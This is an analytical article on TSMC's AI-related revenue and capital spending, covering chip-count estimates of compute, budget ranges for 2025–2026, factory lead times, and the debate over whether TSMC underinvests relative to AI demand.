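Chips start work in data centres some time after TSMC sells them. If the delay is six months and AI revenue grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, the chips entering service at any moment would reflect revenue about a fifth below the current level. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, but a lengthening delay would make working compute fall further behind TSMC's revenue.

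Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres so that its chips would not end up in inventory. By October, 박 reported, the company had sent teams to the United States to inspect power supplies and construction, and still judged demand to be greater than supply. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it also needs to judge demand correctly before it builds more factories, and few outsiders can see as many of its customers' plans as it can.

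A figure for TSMC's revenue per gigawatt of data-centre power would help relate its revenue to compute, because companies often give the size of planned AI data centres in terms of power. An analyst asked for one in October 2025, noting that customers put the cost of a gigawatt at about US$50 billion. TSMC declined to give its share of that amount, according to a machine-generated summary of the call by the company VectorShift.

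### Counting the chips instead

The alternative is to estimate how many accelerators each designer has sold and multiply by their rated speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, does this using designers' accounts, company statements and analysts' estimates. It expresses the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. In January 2026 it estimated that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and that the total had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. An earlier estimate, from 2025, covered only Nvidia's chips, went back to 2019 and put growth at 2.3 times a year.

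TSMC's AI revenue grew more slowly than Epoch AI's compute total. It rose from about US$4.2 billion in 2023 to US$22 billion in 2025, which is 5.2 times overall, or 2.3 times a year. If both figures are right, compute per dollar paid to TSMC rose by roughly 1.4 times a year. That is believable because the period includes the change from Nvidia's A100 to the H100, which was about three times as fast at 16 bits with a single die of similar size, although it used a newer and more expensive process.

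However, Epoch AI's total is a stock, the sum of all chips sold so far, while TSMC's revenue is a flow, the sales of one year. A stock that starts small can grow faster than the yearly additions to it, so some of the difference in growth may not come from better chips. Epoch AI also counts chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on, and infers many of its sales figures from revenue and assumed prices.

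Counting chips captures improvements in design that TSMC's accounts miss, but TSMC's revenue has the advantage of leaving out the designers' profits. The Next Platform estimates very roughly that Nvidia earns six times as much from AI as TSMC does, so a change in Nvidia's prices can change its revenue a lot while TSMC makes the same number of chips. An analyst who estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing its revenue by an assumed price can use TSMC's AI revenue as a check. If the estimate shows shipments doubling in a year when TSMC's AI revenue barely rose, the assumed price is the first thing to re-examine.

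## What does TSMC's capital spending say about future supply?

TSMC's capex gives an earlier but rougher view of supply than its revenue, which records chips it has already made. When TSMC announced its 2026 budget in January of that year, Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The spending was meant to increase output in 2028 and 2029.

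On the April call, TSMC told analysts that a finished factory takes another one to two years to reach full output. Counting construction time as well, a factory begun in early 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

Some of the spending leads to chips sooner. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and spent the rest of the year installing machines. By October it expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. A machine bought for that site in 2026 may therefore produce chips within about a year, while a factory started elsewhere in the same month will take several years. TSMC's yearly budget doesn't separate buildings from machines, so outsiders can't work out the average delay between spending and production.

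### Approvals, budgets and money spent

News reports on TSMC's investment use several figures that are easy to confuse. The board approves spending in batches at its quarterly meetings, for purposes such as building factories or installing packaging machines. Payments can be spread over several years, so a year's approvals do not add up to that year's capital spending. Guidance is management's forecast of capital spending for the calendar year, and the quarterly accounts show what TSMC actually spent.

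TSMC's capital spending in 2025 was US$40.9 billion, within the range it had forecast from the start of the year. That range was initially US$38–42 billion, and TSMC narrowed it to US$40–42 billion in October, according to a copy of the call published by Stock Alarm (2025).

TSMC has changed its 2026 capital spending range much more. It started at US$52–56 billion in January, pointed to the high end in April, and raised the range to US$60–64 billion in July. In October it kept that budget while raising its sales forecast, as Focus Taiwan reported.

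TSMC spent US$11.1 billion in the first quarter, US$15.7 billion in the second and, according to the Chinese transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), US$13.8 billion in the third. The nine-month total of US$40.6 billion is almost as much as it spent in all of 2025. To reach the range, TSMC would have to spend another US$19.4–23.4 billion in the last quarter. Even the low end would be 24% more than it spent in the second quarter, the highest so far this year. If spending falls short, late deliveries or payments delayed until January could explain the gap without any change in demand.

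TSMC's investment pledges cover much longer periods than its yearly capex figures. In July 2026 TSMC added US$100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to US$265 billion. Wei gave no schedule and said the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The money will appear in the yearly capex figures as TSMC spends it, so adding the pledge to those figures would count it twice.

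### The record since 2022

| Year | Capex (US$ billion) | Change on the year | Revenue (US$ billion) | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36.3 | 21% | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.5 | −16% | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | −2% | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 37% | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026 (TSMC's forecasts) | 60–64 | 47–56% | about 176 | 34–36% |

TSMC's capital spending fell by 18% between 2022 and 2024. It fell faster as a share of revenue because sales recovered in 2024 while spending did not. Since then the share has barely changed, even though the amount has doubled. The midpoint of the January 2026 budget was about 34% of the revenue TSMC then expected for the year, and the midpoint of the current budget is about 35% of its latest forecast. Most of the July increase therefore kept spending in line with higher expected sales.

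TSMC plans to spend 70–80% of its 2026 budget on advanced processes, about 10% on specialty processes, and 10–20% on packaging, testing, the masks used to print circuits, and other items. Specialty processes are mostly older ones adapted for products such as image sensors and car chips. At the midpoint of the budget range, advanced processes would get US$43–50 billion, specialty processes about US$6 billion, and the last category US$6–12 billion.

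None of these categories covers AI alone, and the advanced processes also make phone processors and CPUs. In July, an analyst asked for the packaging figure by itself. Wei declined, saying TSMC moves money to whichever machines are limiting production. Testing machines had recently become one of the types in short supply.

### Factory demand in Nystedt's threads

In March 2025, Nystedt also relayed Wei's remarks that customers had booked TSMC's American factories through 2027 and that 11 new production lines in Taiwan would not be enough to meet demand.

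The first remark covers only one factory, because TSMC had no other Arizona factory in volume production at the time, and the second factory will not start until the third quarter of 2027. Full order books there show that American customers wanted local production, but they are weak evidence of worldwide demand. The remark about Taiwan covers more capacity, but a count of production lines is hard to convert into a number of chips because lines differ in size and process. Both remarks are consistent with TSMC's later spending, since it began raising capex that year after two years of decline.

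In November 2025 Nystedt posted a thread on Elon Musk's wish for 100–200 billion AI chips a year and his plan for Tesla to build its own chip factory. The number can't be a forecast of orders, because even 100 billion chips the size of a phone processor, at roughly 600 per wafer, would need about 167 million wafers. That is 14 times what TSMC shipped in 2023, and most AI chips are larger, so they would need even more.

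Musk's factory plan has had more effect. By April 2026 he had announced a project called Terafab, and an analyst asked Wei how TSMC would respond. Wei answered that there were "no shortcuts" to building a factory and learning to run it. In October Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory, Wallstreetcn reported. The talks suggest that TSMC takes the project seriously, but Terafab would face the same delays as TSMC's own factories.

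### Does TSMC invest too little?

In late 2025, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, described TSMC as the brake on the AI build-out. He made the full argument in *TSMC Risk* in January 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that they could not meet demand for AI computing, and Wei had said that cloud companies named TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Thompson traced the shortage to the fall in TSMC's capex in 2023 and 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT, when the cloud companies were starting to raise their budgets sharply. Because factories take so long to build, the lower spending limited chip supply two or three years later.

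Thompson accepts that caution makes sense for TSMC. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are factories and machines, and those costs remain if the orders don't arrive. Spare capacity would also weaken its prices for years. But he argues that TSMC avoids this risk by passing it to the cloud companies, which lose sales when chips run short. He thinks only a credible rival, such as Samsung or Intel, would make TSMC invest more, because it would then risk losing existing business as well as extra sales. He doesn't expect appeals from customers to change its mind.

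TBPN Digest's *TSMC CapEx bottleneck threatens AI expansion as fab capacity lags surging demand* (2026) bases its case that TSMC is underinvesting on capex rising 10% since 2022 while revenue rose 50%. The actual gap was wider, with capex up 13% and revenue up 61% by 2025. But the gap is weaker evidence of underinvestment than it looks, since higher wafer prices and better productivity also raise revenue. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts in April 2026 that revenue should keep growing faster than capex "if we do our job right".

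The timing also helps TSMC's case, because it cut investment during the 2023 slump, when some of its machines stood idle and AI was still a small part of its sales. TSMC did underestimate AI in its forecasts that year, which supports Thompson's account of how the shortage arose, but few companies would have built more factories during such a slump.

Stratechery's summary of Amazon's results in late 2025 reported that power was the constraint at the time, and that Amazon had plenty of chips to give OpenAI. More TSMC capacity would not have immediately given a company in that position more working compute.

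Wei's defence, given in January 2026, is that careless spending would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". He said he was "very nervous" about the budget. He had spent three or four months questioning the cloud companies, which are his customers' customers. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford what they planned to buy.

In July he explained why TSMC doesn't build everything customers ask for. He believed each customer was honest about its own needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, two chip designers can each plan in good faith to win the same contract, and both will ask TSMC for the wafers to fulfil it. Customers also have reason to ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of what they request.

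This makes the shortage hard to measure. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, estimated a wafer shortfall of 20–25%. If he meant a share of what customers wanted, demand was 25–33% above supply. In July 2026, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank told Wei that analysts on the call assumed demand for 3-nanometer and newer processes was 30–50% above supply, and asked whether the gap was larger. Wei said only that it was "a very big gap". Sanders's range covers only the newest processes, where AI demand is strongest, so the two estimates may not conflict. Neither estimate shows how many orders customers would keep if supply became plentiful.

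TSMC's later budget increases address part of Thompson's criticism. When he wrote, the midpoint of the 2026 budget implied growth of 32%, less than in 2025, but the current budget implies 52%. According to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), a set of notes on his newsletter, Thompson already thought by April that TSMC's tone had shifted from sceptical to convinced. The investment research firm Morningstar interpreted the July increase as a response to cloud companies' higher budgets for 2027, and raised its forecasts of TSMC's capex for 2026–2030 by an average of 22%.

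It is less clear whether competition also pushed TSMC to spend more. In April Wei said TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand, not in response to competitors. In July, when an analyst asked whether competitive pressure affected the planning, he said it "definitely" did. By then Musk had announced Terafab and customers were talking to Samsung and Intel, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from rivals and how much from stronger demand.

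The increases also don't show whether TSMC should have built more in 2023, and they will do little to relieve the shortage before 2028. TSMC has given no budget for 2027, saying only that spending in 2026–2028 will be significantly higher than the US$101 billion of the previous three years. Spending could meet that description without rising after 2026, because three years at the 2026 level would total about US$186 billion. For 2027, Wallstreetcn cites forecasts of US$85 billion from Goldman Sachs and US$90 billion from UBS, and an average of US$75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

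### What a bigger budget buys

A 52% rise in capex will add less than 52% more new capacity, because each unit of capacity costs more. TSMC told investors in January that the capex needed for 1,000 wafers a month is substantially higher for its 2-nanometer process than for 3-nanometer, and will be higher again for the next generation. In July Wei gave rising machine prices as the second reason for raising the budget, after demand. If the average cost of capacity rose by 20%, for example, the 2026 budget would buy about 26% more new capacity than the 2025 budget.

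Building abroad raises costs further. TSMC listed overseas expansion among the reasons its capex has to rise, and it expects new foreign factories to lower its gross margin by 3–4 percentage points over the next several years. A dollar spent in Arizona therefore probably buys less capacity than one spent in Taiwan, though it may make supply safer from a war or blockade.

Some of the increase may also be due to timing. In April, Wei attributed the move to the high end of the range partly to TSMC's efforts to get machines delivered sooner. A machine that arrives in December instead of March shifts capex from the later year to the earlier one, but adds only three months of production.

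TSMC gives a few capacity forecasts, which avoid these problems. According to Wallstreetcn, Wei said in October that yearly capacity for the 2-nanometer family would more than double in 2027. This forecast is a better guide to future supply than the budget, but the process is new, so capacity is growing from a small base, and phone makers will take some of the output.

Finished wafers also need packaging. Huang said packaging, testing and mask-making used to receive less than 10% of capex. They now receive 10–20% of a much larger budget, but packaging was still short in July. Stratechery notes that chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. The state's new wafer factories will depend on packaging lines in Taiwan until TSMC opens its first Arizona packaging plant, for which it was still seeking permits in January 2026.

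Equipment makers could also slow the expansion. The most advanced processes need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC said in July that it saw no bottleneck to its plans because it orders well in advance. In October it acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply but left its budget unchanged. When buyers compete for a fixed number of machines, their spending can raise prices without producing more machines.

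Memory makers also have to expand, with their own money. Electricity limits both chip factories and data centres. When an analyst asked in January whether data centres would have enough power, Wei replied that he worried first about the supply in Taiwan, where TSMC needs more electricity to run its new factories.
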